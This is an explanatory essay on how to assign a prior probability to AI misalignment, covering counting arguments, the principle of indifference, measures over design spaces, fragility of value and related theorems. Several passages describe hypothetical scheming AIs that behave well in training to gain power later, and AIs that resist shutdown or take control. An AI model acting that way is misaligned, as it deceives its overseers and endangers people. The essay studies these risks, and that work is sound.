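# Assigning a prior probability to misaligned AI when the space of possible designs has no known measure

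## The question, and what a probability over designs requires

An AI system is misaligned when its goals or dispositions differ in important ways from what its designers intended, and aligned otherwise. People disagree widely about how likely a future AI is to be misaligned, and part of the disagreement is about method. Some writers reason from the whole range of AI systems that could exist, called the design space. They argue that if only a small fraction of those systems would have goals people could accept, the system somebody actually builds will probably not have such goals. This is a counting argument, which infers that X is likely because more of the possibilities are X.

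Suppose we don't know which AI someone will build, but we do know that few possible designs have some property. Does that fix the probability that the AI will have it? A typical exchange on this question appears in the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. One commenter imagines an enormous transformer (the kind of neural network behind current language models) and every possible combination of its numerical settings. The commenter supposes that some fraction of these combinations would yield a superintelligence, and that a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The post's author accepts this as a fairly reasonable place to start, but doubts that anyone can draw strong conclusions from the space alone, without specifying the process that selects a system from it. To judge between them, we need to know what "fraction" means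 for such a set, and what turns a fraction into a probability.

### Chance, epistemic probability and priors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts of probability. The first is physical chance, which is a property of a process, such as the decay of a radium atom, and does not depend on what anyone thinks. The second is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, such as how strongly seismological data support the claim that California will have an earthquake this decade. The third is credence, a person's degree of confidence. Evidential support and credence are both kinds of epistemic probability because they depend on what somebody knows or believes.

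A loaded die shows how chance and epistemic probability can differ. Someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not towards which face, knows that the six faces have unequal chances. That person still has no reason to expect a four more than a two, and may reasonably assign each face a probability of 1/6.

For AI, a chance would be something like the long-run share of training runs that produce a misaligned system when a laboratory repeats one procedure from different random starting points. Counting arguments do not supply that number, since no laboratory picks its system at random from the design space. In the critical essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges notes that the nearest real equivalent to a random draw is a large untrained network, which outputs nothing or noise. So if a counting argument yields a probability at all, it is an epistemic one.

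Epistemic probabilities are always relative to some information, and it is easy to lose track of which. This problem arises in the debate over cosmic fine-tuning, which concerns the narrow ranges that certain physical constants must fall in for life to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* explains that because we already know life exists, its epistemic probability is 1 unless we deliberately set that knowledge aside and ask what to expect without it. Assigning a probability over AI designs similarly involves setting knowledge aside, since people who ask about misalignment usually know that developers train their systems on human writing and keep the ones that prove useful. A probability that ignores this information is a legitimate starting point, provided that we take it into account later.

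The standard way of bringing it back distinguishes a prior probability, held before some piece of evidence arrives, from a posterior probability, held afterwards. The rule that links them is conditionalization. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* it takes two main steps: drop every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. With a fair die, the prior for a four is 1/6. On learning that the result is even, one strikes out one, three and five, and the posterior for a four is 1/3. In symbols, the posterior of a hypothesis H on evidence E is

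P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The prior can dominate the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aligned system passes a certain audit 90 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 30 per cent of the time, and that a new system passes. With a prior of 0.5 for misalignment, the posterior is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 0.25. With a prior of 0.99, it is about 0.97. Two people who agree about the audit can therefore disagree about whether the system is probably misaligned, and the one who starts at 0.99 often does so because of a counting argument.

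The axioms of probability require only that probabilities are never negative, that the whole space has probability 1, and that the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B when the two cannot both happen. This leaves the choice of prior open. Subjective Bayesians hold that any prior meeting such coherence requirements is permissible. Objective Bayesians want a further rule to keep bias out, and have most often proposed the principle of indifference.

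### The principle of indifference

Under the principle of indifference, possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its name in 1921, though he criticised it. It works well for an ordinary die. There is no reason to favour any of the six faces, so each gets 1/6, and an even number gets 3/6 because three of the faces are even. Pierre-Simon Laplace had already treated probability in general as the ratio of favourable cases to all equally possible cases.

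The principle of indifference works for a die because of what we already know about dice. We can count the faces, and what we know about cubes and tumbling bears equally on each one. Having balanced evidence like this is much better than having no evidence. Someone wondering about a future AI has no agreed list of possibilities and no comparable symmetry to appeal to.

Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, stresses that every use of the principle of indifference depends on first deciding which cases are basic. He imagines a process of unknown bias that produces either A or B, run nine times. One might be indifferent over the 512 possible sequences. After eight Bs, two equally probable sequences remain, so the probability of a ninth B is 1/2, the same as before any results were observed. One might instead be indifferent over the ten possible totals of B, from zero to nine, and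 divide each total's probability equally among its sequences. Nine Bs then starts with probability 1/10, while eight Bs followed by an A starts with 1/90, because it shares its total with eight other sequences. After eight Bs, the probability of a ninth is therefore 9/10. If B means "the system behaved acceptably", whether a good record raises the probability of further acceptable behaviour depends on which cases are treated as basic.

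### What a measure adds to a set

A set is a collection of members, with no information about how large one part is compared with another. A measure gives each region of a space a size, so that the sizes of separate regions add up to the size of those regions combined. Length, area and volume are measures. A probability measure is a measure that gives the whole space size 1.

Counting the members of a finite set is one way to measure it, and the obvious one for a die, but counting is not a useful measure for infinite sets. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, consider a physical constant that must lie in a very short interval for life to exist. They observe that this interval contains exactly as many values as the entire number line. For example, the function tan(π(x − ½)) pairs every number strictly between 0 and 1 with a different real number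 and leaves no real number out. So anyone who calls the interval small is measuring it by length rather than by number of members.

Number and size can differ even more sharply, as in the Cantor set. This is the set of points left in the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. The removed lengths (1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on) add up to 1, so the remaining points have total length zero. Yet ThatsMaths' *The Size of Things* (2021) shows that there are as many of them as there are real numbers.

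Giving every possibility the same probability does not work either. On a continuous space, all points can have the same probability only if that probability is zero, and a design that starts at zero stays there under conditionalization whatever the evidence. On an infinite list, such as the list of all computer programs, no equal assignment adds up to 1, because the total is infinite if each program gets the same positive number and zero if each gets zero. Infinite ranges cause further problems, discussed at length in the fine-tuning debate.

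Computers store a network's weights at limited precision, so the possible values are finite and can be counted, but counting them is still a choice of measure. In the common 16-bit format, about 48 per cent of the finite values lie between −1 and 1, because the format packs its values densely near zero. By length, the same interval makes up less than 0.002 per cent of the range the format covers. Someone who counts values and someone who measures lengths will therefore disagree enormously about how much of the space has small weights, even though neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

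A measure that satisfies the axioms above may still not be a probability. Mass and volume satisfy them once scaled so that the total is 1, but nobody takes them for probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on interpretations of probability attributes this to the fact that they do not guide belief the way probabilities do. Finding that acceptable designs fill a tiny volume is a result in geometry. Concluding that an acceptable design is improbable also requires a reason to spread confidence in proportion to that volume.

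### When a prior is determinate

A prior is determinate about an event when it assigns that event exactly one probability. This requires a definite space of possibilities, a single probability measure on that space, and an event that picks out a definite region of it. The last condition fails if "ways that matter" has no clear boundary, because "misaligned" then doesn't pick out an exact region, and even a perfect measure would give a range of probabilities.

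The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the contrast with an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3. For blue, the information allows anything from 0 to 2/3, and an imprecise prior represents this with a set of probability functions, one for each possible mixture. The principle of indifference would replace the set with a single function that gives blue 1/3, the same as red, although the evidence behind the two figures is quite different. Isaac Levi, whose views are discussed in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that it is sometimes rational to make no determinate judgement at all. An imprecise prior in this sense is different from a precise opinion that someone has trouble putting into words.

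### Three ways to describe a design

Before anyone can measure the design space, they need a way to describe the designs in it, and at least three are in use. One can describe an AI by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), by its input-output behaviour (what it does in response to each possible input), or by its goals.

Many different weight settings can produce the same behaviour. In a simple layered network, reordering the units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not any output. A layer of a thousand units has more than 10^2567 possible orderings.

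Suppose, for example, that a toy network has two weights, each a whole number from 1 to 6, and multiplies its input by both. Its behaviour depends only on the product of the weights, so the settings (2,6), (3,4), (4,3) and (6,2) all multiply the input by 12. Suppose also that the network's "goal" is whether that product is odd or even, and that odd is acceptable.

| Description | Possibilities | Acceptable | Share acceptable |
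|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 36 settings | 9 | 1/4 |
| Behaviour | 18 products | 6 | 1/3 |
| Goals | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Every row has the same network and property, and only the level at which one counts changes. A measure on the weights determines the measure on behaviours, because the probability of each behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of the settings that produce it. Multiplying by 12, for example, has probability 4/36, while multiplying by 1 has probability 1/36. But giving the two goals equal probability does not determine how that probability is spread over the settings that produce them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares the move from whole minds to goals with a map projection, on which Greenland can look almost as large as Africa.

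Inferring goals from behaviour is harder with real systems than in the toy example, because the observed behaviour can fit more than one goal. The case that worries people most is scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power later for other ends. A schemer may give the same outputs as an aligned system on every training input and behave differently only when it has an opportunity to gain power. A count of behaviours on training inputs alone would treat the two as one design.

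### The choices, in order

Producing a prior over AI designs requires making seven choices, and judging someone else's prior requires looking for those choices in it. The order matters because later choices depend on earlier ones.

1. The event comes first. Misalignment and scheming are different events, and because a schemer pursues ends that its designers did not intend, scheming can never be the more probable of the two.
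2. Next is the variable over which to spread probability, whether weights, behaviour, goals or something else. Indifference over different variables gives contradictory answers, which is the source of its well-known paradoxes.
3. The space then needs limits. An acceptable region is small only in comparison with some range, and somebody has to say where that range ends.
4. Within those limits, designs need a weighting. Equal weights are one option, and giving more weight to simpler designs is another.
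5. A robustness check asks whether the conclusion holds under the other measures that a reasonable person might have chosen.
6. The result then has to face the evidence about training, since developers arrive at their systems by training them and some designs may be far easier to reach than others.
7. Last is the form of the report: a single number, a range, or a statement that the evidence does not support either.

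## Stating the narrow-target argument and its two opposite uses

The narrow-target argument is the best-known reason for starting with a high probability of misalignment. It has four steps.

1. An AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. Human values have many parts, and losing just one of them could leave a future that contains nothing people care about.
3. So the goals that people could accept fill only a tiny region of the space of possible goals.
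4. So a powerful AI will probably have a goal outside that region.

The first three steps describe the space, but the fourth predicts something about an AI that somebody builds, so it needs a probability measure over goals. Calling the region tiny in step 3 already assumes some way of measuring size, but a size need not be a probability. *Counting arguments in AI safety* observes that many arguments about future AI get from size to probability by implicitly assuming something like a uniform prior over goals.

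### Why almost any goal is possible

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the first step the orthogonality thesis. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point represents a possible agent. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be enormously skilled in this sense and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to compute digits of pi forever.

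Bostrom argues that a being could be highly intelligent without working out what is morally right and wanting to do it. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. He does allow that some goals and levels of intelligence may not go together. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

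The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. He also does not think it makes an AI's goals unpredictable. Competent designers may succeed in giving a system the goal they chose, and a digital copy of a human brain may keep that person's motives. In either case, most of the probability would be concentrated in a small part of the graph. Bostrom makes one remark directly about likelihood: an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. But that is a claim about how people build AI, and he made it before developers began training large models on human writing.

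Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a similar picture in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences. On his map, all human minds are a tiny dot surrounded by a vast region of other minds. If we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky uses this count to warn against saying that all minds do something or that none do, but he doesn't turn it into a probability that a particular AI will have a particular property.

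### Why a near miss might be worthless

Yudkowsky argues for the second step in *Value is Fragile*, from the same site. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery and friendship, but not care whether it had discovered anything or had a friend. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He claims that losing any one of several values would be fatal, but not that every loss would be.

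The narrow-target argument relies on both complexity and fragility. Complexity makes the exact target small, and fragility means that neighbouring goals don't count as good enough. The two properties are separate. A photograph takes a long description but is still recognisable with a few pixels missing, while a short password is useless with one character wrong.

The complexity and fragility of human values don't determine the probability that an AI will acquire them, because that also depends on whether it acquires each part independently of the others. Suppose that human values have fifty indispensable parts and that an AI has a 90 per cent chance of acquiring each. If the chances are independent, the chance of acquiring all fifty is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent. If the AI acquires either all the parts or none, perhaps because it learns them all from the same human writing, the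 chance is 90 per cent.

Yudkowsky's own claim about probability is conditional. He writes that if the chain of inheritance from human morals breaks, the future will very probably be dull and pointless. Someone who accepts this still has to estimate how likely the chain is to break. If the probability of a break is 0.2, and the probability of a pointless future given a break is 0.95, then the probability of both is 0.19.

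### Writing values down, learning them and acting on them

Value specification, also called value identification, is the problem of stating human values in a usable form. People can easily confuse it with other tasks.

The most direct approach is to write the values down. In a story by Yudkowsky, a person whose mother needs rescuing from a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, but forgets to ask that she arrive alive and unburned. Any list of requirements is likely to have such gaps. A more promising approach is to have a machine learn the values. Nobody can write a good rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a system can learn to do it from examples, and MIRI proposed learning values in a similar way. The remaining task is to get the system to act on what it has learned. People, for example, know that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to reproduction,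 but they still use contraception.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made part of this problem easier than MIRI expected. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. He claimed that people could soon ask such a model how good an outcome was and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. They would then have an explicit value function, which somebody could in principle connect to a system that maximises it. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

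Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that he had always regarded the second as the hard part. He thinks complexity matters because a complicated set of values won't get into the preferences by luck.

A commenter summarized the disagreement as a question about message length, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. Human values may take a long message to spell out, but an instruction to ask GPT what is good is very short. If coin flips determined an AI's goal, a goal that takes n bits to specify would come up with probability 2^−n. Suppose, for illustration, that human values take 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 20 bits to point to inside a model that already represents them. The probability of getting them would then rise from about 1 in 10^301 to about 1 in a million. But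 the same model would also make many other goals easier to point to, and coin flips don't determine the goals of real systems.

Another commenter replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, but does nothing to solve alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than a superintelligence and lacks the context of its decisions, whereas a language model inside the system could share its knowledge and follow its reasoning. One participant suggested that what matters is how simple the desired goal is, given everything the AI already knows about the world, compared with other goals that would do equally well in training. Another asked what evidence could show that a model only predicts human preferences without holding any of them.

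Barnett's evidence best supports the claim that values can be written down and learned. It undercuts one reason for thinking the target unreachable, which is that nobody could give a training process a usable description of it. The evidence gives less support to the claim that a trained system will act on those values when it is far more capable and the situation is new. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty lies there.

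Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that training on human writing helps, but deny that it helps enough. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the situation to a million monkeys at typewriters. Asking for only the first act of *Hamlet*, and correcting the typing errors, makes success astronomically more likely, but still hopeless. This comparison supplies a measure by assuming that the monkeys hit keys at random, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a system towards responses that people reward. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result of training is a complex tangle of drives that won't match what people want, but the comparison with random typing cannot establish that.

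A tiny target can still be easy to hit for someone aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which discusses whether humanity might reach a very good future, gives the example of flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, and very few genomes code for wings, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight, and animals evolved flight more than once because natural selection favoured it. How far this applies to AI depends partly on whether developers can tell when they have missed. They can easily see when an aircraft fails to fly, but a scheming AI would look like a success for as long as that served its plans.

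### What counts as a hit

The probability also depends on how good an outcome has to be to count as a success. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that slightly wrong values could ruin the future if an AI held them as long-term goals and optimised for them extremely hard. But he argues that developers don't need to build such an AI and could instead aim for one that follows instructions without "rogue behaviour" such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world.

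For this purpose, the AI's motives could be quite alien as long as they led it to refuse opportunities to go rogue. They would need to do this only on the dangerous inputs the AI actually met. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use. He does not think the approach is safe, because an AI might find a harmful plan that its motives happened not to rule out, and because strange motives make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is the better near-term aim, but they expect attempts to build one to fail.

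Human survival is a still less demanding standard. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that it requires only "AI indifference", in which powerful systems have no reason to destroy humanity. Such systems might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. In the paper, humanity's destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI systems merely holding political control.

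Four imaginary AIs show how much the standard matters.

| AI | Has full human values | Follows instructions safely | Leaves humanity alive and free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent ruler that takes over the world | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obedient assistant with strange motives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recluse that wants only to do mathematics | No | No | Yes |
| Paperclip maximiser that uses up the Earth | No | No | No |

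If all four were equally likely, the probability of failure would be 3/4 by either of the first two standards and 1/4 by the third. Different AIs meet the first two standards. Carlsmith points out that even an AI with perfect long-term values would have reason to take control, so it would fail as a safe follower of instructions.

It is therefore a mistake to calculate the size of the first target and report it as the probability of extinction. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky says that the difficulty he means by the difficulty of alignment is building an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone, not giving it perfect values. An argument from the fragility of value to extinction requires the further premise that AIs with imperfect values would usually kill everyone.

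Cappelen and colleagues support a premise of this kind without counting goals, and say that AI systems do not form goals at random. They expect companies to build AI workers that promote one firm's interests against another's, and expect AIs to compete with people for scarce resources. They also doubt that indifference would last, because if an AI flew off into space, its developers would try again to build one they could use.

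### What the 2026 fragility theorems prove

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the claim that near misses can be disastrous. In its model, a function f gives the value that humans assign to each possible state of the world, and training produces an AI with its own value function, g. The researchers cannot make g identical to f, but they can guarantee that g is a proxy for f, meaning that it passes some test of similarity. They then deploy the AI.

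The AI begins with a probability distribution p over states, which gives every state some chance. As its optimising power k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability goes to states where g is at or arbitrarily close to its highest value. One rule that behaves like this, for a finite number of states, is the Boltzmann optimizer, which gives state x the probability

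p(x)e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(k·g(y)),

where the sum runs over every state y. A proxy is catastrophic if, as k grows without limit, expected human value falls to the lowest level that any state allows. This has to hold for every starting distribution and every optimizer, not just the Boltzmann one. A weaker condition sets some threshold η and requires only that expected human value end up no higher than η.

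The first theorems cover a world with finitely many states and values from 0 to 1. g passes the test if it differs from f on at most a fraction β of the states, counting each state equally. If humans consider no state perfect and do not value all states the same, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when the test allows g to be wrong about at least one state, meaning β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.

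In the paper's example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. Each of two trains can go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn.

| Final state | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI is right about three states out of four, so it passes a test with β = 1/4. If all four states start out equally likely and the AI is a Boltzmann optimizer, expected human value is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10 and less than 0.0001 at k = 100. An AI with the correct values would reach about 0.87 at k = 10. A larger world also requires a stricter test, which is harder to achieve. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so ruling out every catastrophic proxy would require an error rate below one in a million.

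The situation improves if humans regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic AI then has to be wrong about all of those states and at least one other. When humans use at least three different values, the threshold for β becomes the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. With 1,000 perfect states in a million, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent.

The second result concerns a continuous world with any fixed number of dimensions, and value functions that are continuous and reach both 0 and 1. The test requires that g differ from f by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β, when states are sampled from some probability density. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every f, however small α and β are. To build one, they add a very thin spike to f at its worst point, so that the AI values that point most. If the spike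 is thin enough, the sampling almost never lands on it. The proof relies on sampling from a density, because if humans have a single worst state and the test always checks it, no proxy that passes can be fully catastrophic, though some can come arbitrarily close.

The third result is the closest to Yudkowsky's examples. In it, human value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness, and more of any attribute is always better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell earlier found conditions under which leaving one attribute out always leads to catastrophe. Cross and colleagues instead assume that the AI cares about every attribute but may trade them off differently than humans do. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states where increasing any attribute means reducing another. When the set of feasible combinations is bounded, a proxy that pushes human value down to η or below exists exactly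 when humans value some point on the frontier at η or less.

For example, suppose that an AI can produce any non-negative amounts a and b that sum to at most 10, that humans value the result at 2a + b, and that the AI values it at a + 2b. The best outcome for humans is a = 10 and b = 0, which they value at 20. The AI will choose a = 0 and b = 10, which they value at 10. No other trade-off error would leave humans worse off, since 10 is the lowest human value on the frontier, where a + b = 10. A complete collapse in human value requires an oddly shaped set of feasible states, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but not very natural.

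These theorems all show that catastrophic proxies exist. The paper acknowledges that it does not show such proxies to be likely, which would require a prior over the value functions that training might produce. It also describes the spiked function in its second proof as unnatural, and predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned when the test is strict. The test in the finite model includes a measure over states of the world, but the paper has no measure over goals.

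In the railway example, the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on which errors are likely. Suppose that the AI's values come in steps of 0.1 and that it may be wrong about one state at most. Then 41 value functions meet this condition: the correct one, and ten wrong values for each of four states. Only one is catastrophic, because the AI has to value the crash at exactly 1 to prefer it to everything else. If all 41 are equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is about 2.4 per cent. But if training never includes a crash, the AI might well value everything correctly except the crash. If the ten wrong values for the crash are equally likely, the probability is then 10 per cent. A programming error that reversed the sign of the penalty for crashing could bring it close to certainty.

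### The same reasoning in the other direction

On the equal-weights count, the catastrophic AI in the railway example is also a narrow target. The same form of argument that gives a high prior to misalignment in general therefore gives a low prior to any one specific kind of misaligned AI. For example, an AI that wants to exterminate humanity as an end in itself must have a particular goal out of an enormous number of possibilities, just like an AI with exactly the right values. Anyone who infers that an acceptable goal is unlikely because few goals are acceptable should also infer that a genocidal goal is unlikely because few goals are genocidal.

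These conclusions are compatible because they concern different events. Divide the space of goals into 1,000 regions of equal probability, of which one is acceptable and another consists of goals that have human extinction as their final aim. The probability of misalignment is 0.999, and the probability of an AI that wants extinction for its own sake is 0.001. In general, if the misaligned goals M divide into separate kinds M₁ to Mₙ, then

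P(M) = P(M₁) + P(M₂) + … + P(Mₙ),

and the total can be close to 1 although every term is tiny. In the same way, each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, and some ticket will win.

A low prior for one particular catastrophe is therefore no evidence against the narrow-target argument, and the argument by itself gives no reason to expect that catastrophe. Even if we learned that the AI in this example was misaligned, we should assign only about a 0.1 per cent probability to its wanting extinction for its own sake.

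An AI could destroy humanity without having this as its final aim. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. A sand-counter and a paperclip maximiser might both take control of the Earth. If a share s of the 999 misaligned regions leads to catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 0.999 × s, which is almost equal to s. The mirror-image argument therefore gives a low prior to an AI whose final aim is catastrophe, but it gives a low prior to catastrophe itself only if s is small. Scheming raises a similar issue, since many different final goals could lead an AI to scheme.

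The size of s is disputed, and mathematicians have tried to prove theorems about how many goals favour seeking power. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies to Cappelen and colleagues that instrumental convergence is a weaker thesis than people often assume. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. To conclude that AIs would destroy humanity, one would have to show that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is the AI's best option all things considered, even if this destroys humanity. Svarc also points out that nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power without automatically destroying humanity.

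In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne largely accept these points and say they never claimed alignment was extremely improbable. But they add that peace between states depends on each being able to hurt the other, and people might be unable to hurt a much stronger AI. They also suggest that AIs could have more reason to seek power if people constantly replaced them and frustrated their goals. Both considerations concern an AI's situation, so they could raise someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe even if that person had no idea how to put a measure on goals.

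## Choosing what to be indifferent about

The narrow-target argument spreads probability evenly over goals. Spreading it evenly over behaviours or weights instead would usually give a different answer, because a spread that is even over one variable is normally uneven over another. Keynes recognised this weakness in the principle of indifference, warning that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions" (quoted in the University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox*). Philosophers who want to keep the principle therefore restrict it to certain privileged variables. This restriction can help with AI only if AI designs have such a variable and somebody can identify it.

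### Why the unrestricted principle contradicts itself

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle about an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. If someone picks a chord at random, meaning a straight line from one point on the circle to another, how likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides? If the circle has radius 1, a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. But there are at least three reasonable ways to spread probability evenly over chords.

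- **By endpoints.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if its other end lies on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- **By distance from the centre.** The distance can be anything from 0 to 1, and distances below 1/2 give a long chord. The probability is 1/2.
- **By midpoint.** Every point inside the circle, apart from the centre, is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is long if its midpoint lies in a smaller circle of radius 1/2. That circle has area π/4, while the whole has area π, so the probability is 1/4.

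We can compare the three methods by working out what each implies about the chord's distance from the centre.

| Even spread over | Probability that the distance is below x | At x = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | (2/π) arcsin x | 1/3 |
| Distance | x | 1/2 |
| Midpoints | x² | 1/4 |

The methods are all geometrically correct, but they use different probability measures on the same set of chords, and "at random" doesn't specify which measure to use.

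Huemer (2009) gives a more everyday example in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. Sue drove 100 miles in one to two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. What is the probability that the trip took at most an hour and a half? If all durations are equally likely, the answer is 1/2, because 1 to 1.5 hours is half the range. But a trip of an hour and a half means an average speed of 66⅔ miles per hour, so if all speeds are equally likely, the answer is (100 − 66⅔)/50, or 2/3.

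The answers differ because duration is 100 divided by speed. Going from 50 to 60 miles per hour saves Sue twenty minutes, while going from 90 to 100 saves her less than seven. An even spread over speeds therefore puts more probability on short durations than on long ones. The probability density at a duration of t hours is 2/t², which falls from 2 at one hour to 1/2 at two hours.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question does have a correct answer. As *What makes a probability question well defined part II* explains, he reasoned that because the question doesn't give the circle's size or position, any answer should stay the same when either changes. An even spread over distances meets this condition, so the condition favours 1/2. An even spread over midpoints fails it, because chords whose midpoints are spread evenly inside one circle don't have evenly spread midpoints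 inside a smaller circle off to one side.

Philosophers still dispute Jaynes's solution. Even if it works, it needs a set of changes that clearly make no difference to the problem. Some changes to a neural network meet this condition, such as reordering the units in a hidden layer, and a sensible prior would treat the reordered networks alike. But this doesn't help us compare the probabilities of networks that behave differently.

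Another popular repair is the maximum entropy principle, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, found that it does no better with the chord. If we know only the limits of a continuous variable, the most spread-out distribution over it is the flat one, so for Sue's trip we still have to choose between speed and duration.

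Intuition sometimes settles which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Huemer imagines having an unknown playing card in his pocket. The probability that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. One could instead divide the possibilities into a three, a four and anything else, give each 1/3, and then give a four an even chance of being a club, which makes the answer 1/6. Nobody finds this division as natural as a list of the 52 cards. But for Sue's trip, speed and duration both seem natural, so choosing between them requires a further rule.

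### Huemer's rule

Huemer proposes that we should be indifferent over the variable that explains the others, a rule he calls the Explanatory Priority Proviso. If the alternatives in one division of the possibilities are explanatorily prior to those in another, we should give the first set equal probabilities and derive the probabilities of the second set from them. For continuous variables, we should use a flat density over the explanatorily prior variable.

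One fact is explanatorily prior to another if it is the right kind of fact to help explain it. Causes are prior to their effects, earlier events to later ones, and the parts of an object to the whole. A fact is also prior to anything that holds in virtue of it, as the arrangement of a chair's parts is prior to its being a chair. Huemer adds that at least some cases of supervenience count too. For example, pain supervenes on the physical state of the brain if two people can't differ in how much pain they feel without their brains differing physically.

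He tests the rule on an example. Someone has drawn one marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles. If it was red, that person made sure a lamp was on, and otherwise made sure it was off. Indifference between on and off gives "on" a probability of 1/2, while indifference among the three colours gives it 1/3. 1/3 seems right, and the rule gives the same answer because the draw came first and caused the state of the lamp.

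In Huemer's other test, which is closer to our problem, scientists have created a conscious brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states. Of these, 100,000 produce pain, 50,000 produce pleasure, and the rest produce neither. Indifference over pain, pleasure and neutrality gives pain a probability of 1/3. But the physical state determines how the brain feels, so Huemer spreads probability evenly over physical states and gets 100,000/4,000,000, or 0.025.

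Huemer chooses 2/3 in Sue's case because her speed causes the trip to take as long as it does. He relies on what explains what in the world rather than on how people define speed in terms of distance and time, since two people might have learned the concepts in different orders.

The rule also applies to Eagle's process that produces A or B on each of nine runs. Huemer assumes that the process has a fixed chance c of producing B and that this chance helps explain the individual results, so he uses a flat density over c from 0 to 1. The probability of eight Bs in a row is then the average of c⁸, which is 1/9, and the probability of nine is 1/10. After eight Bs, the probability of a ninth is (1/10)/(1/9), or 9/10, the same as with indifference over totals. After i Bs in a row, the probability of another B is (i + 1)/(i + 2).

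This result depends on a position in metaphysics. On the view associated with David Hume and David Lewis, laws and chances merely summarize what happens, so individual outcomes would be more basic than the chance. Huemer's rule would then call for indifference over sequences, and the probability of a ninth B would stay at 1/2. People who accept the same rule and the same evidence can therefore disagree about this probability if they disagree about whether chances explain outcomes.

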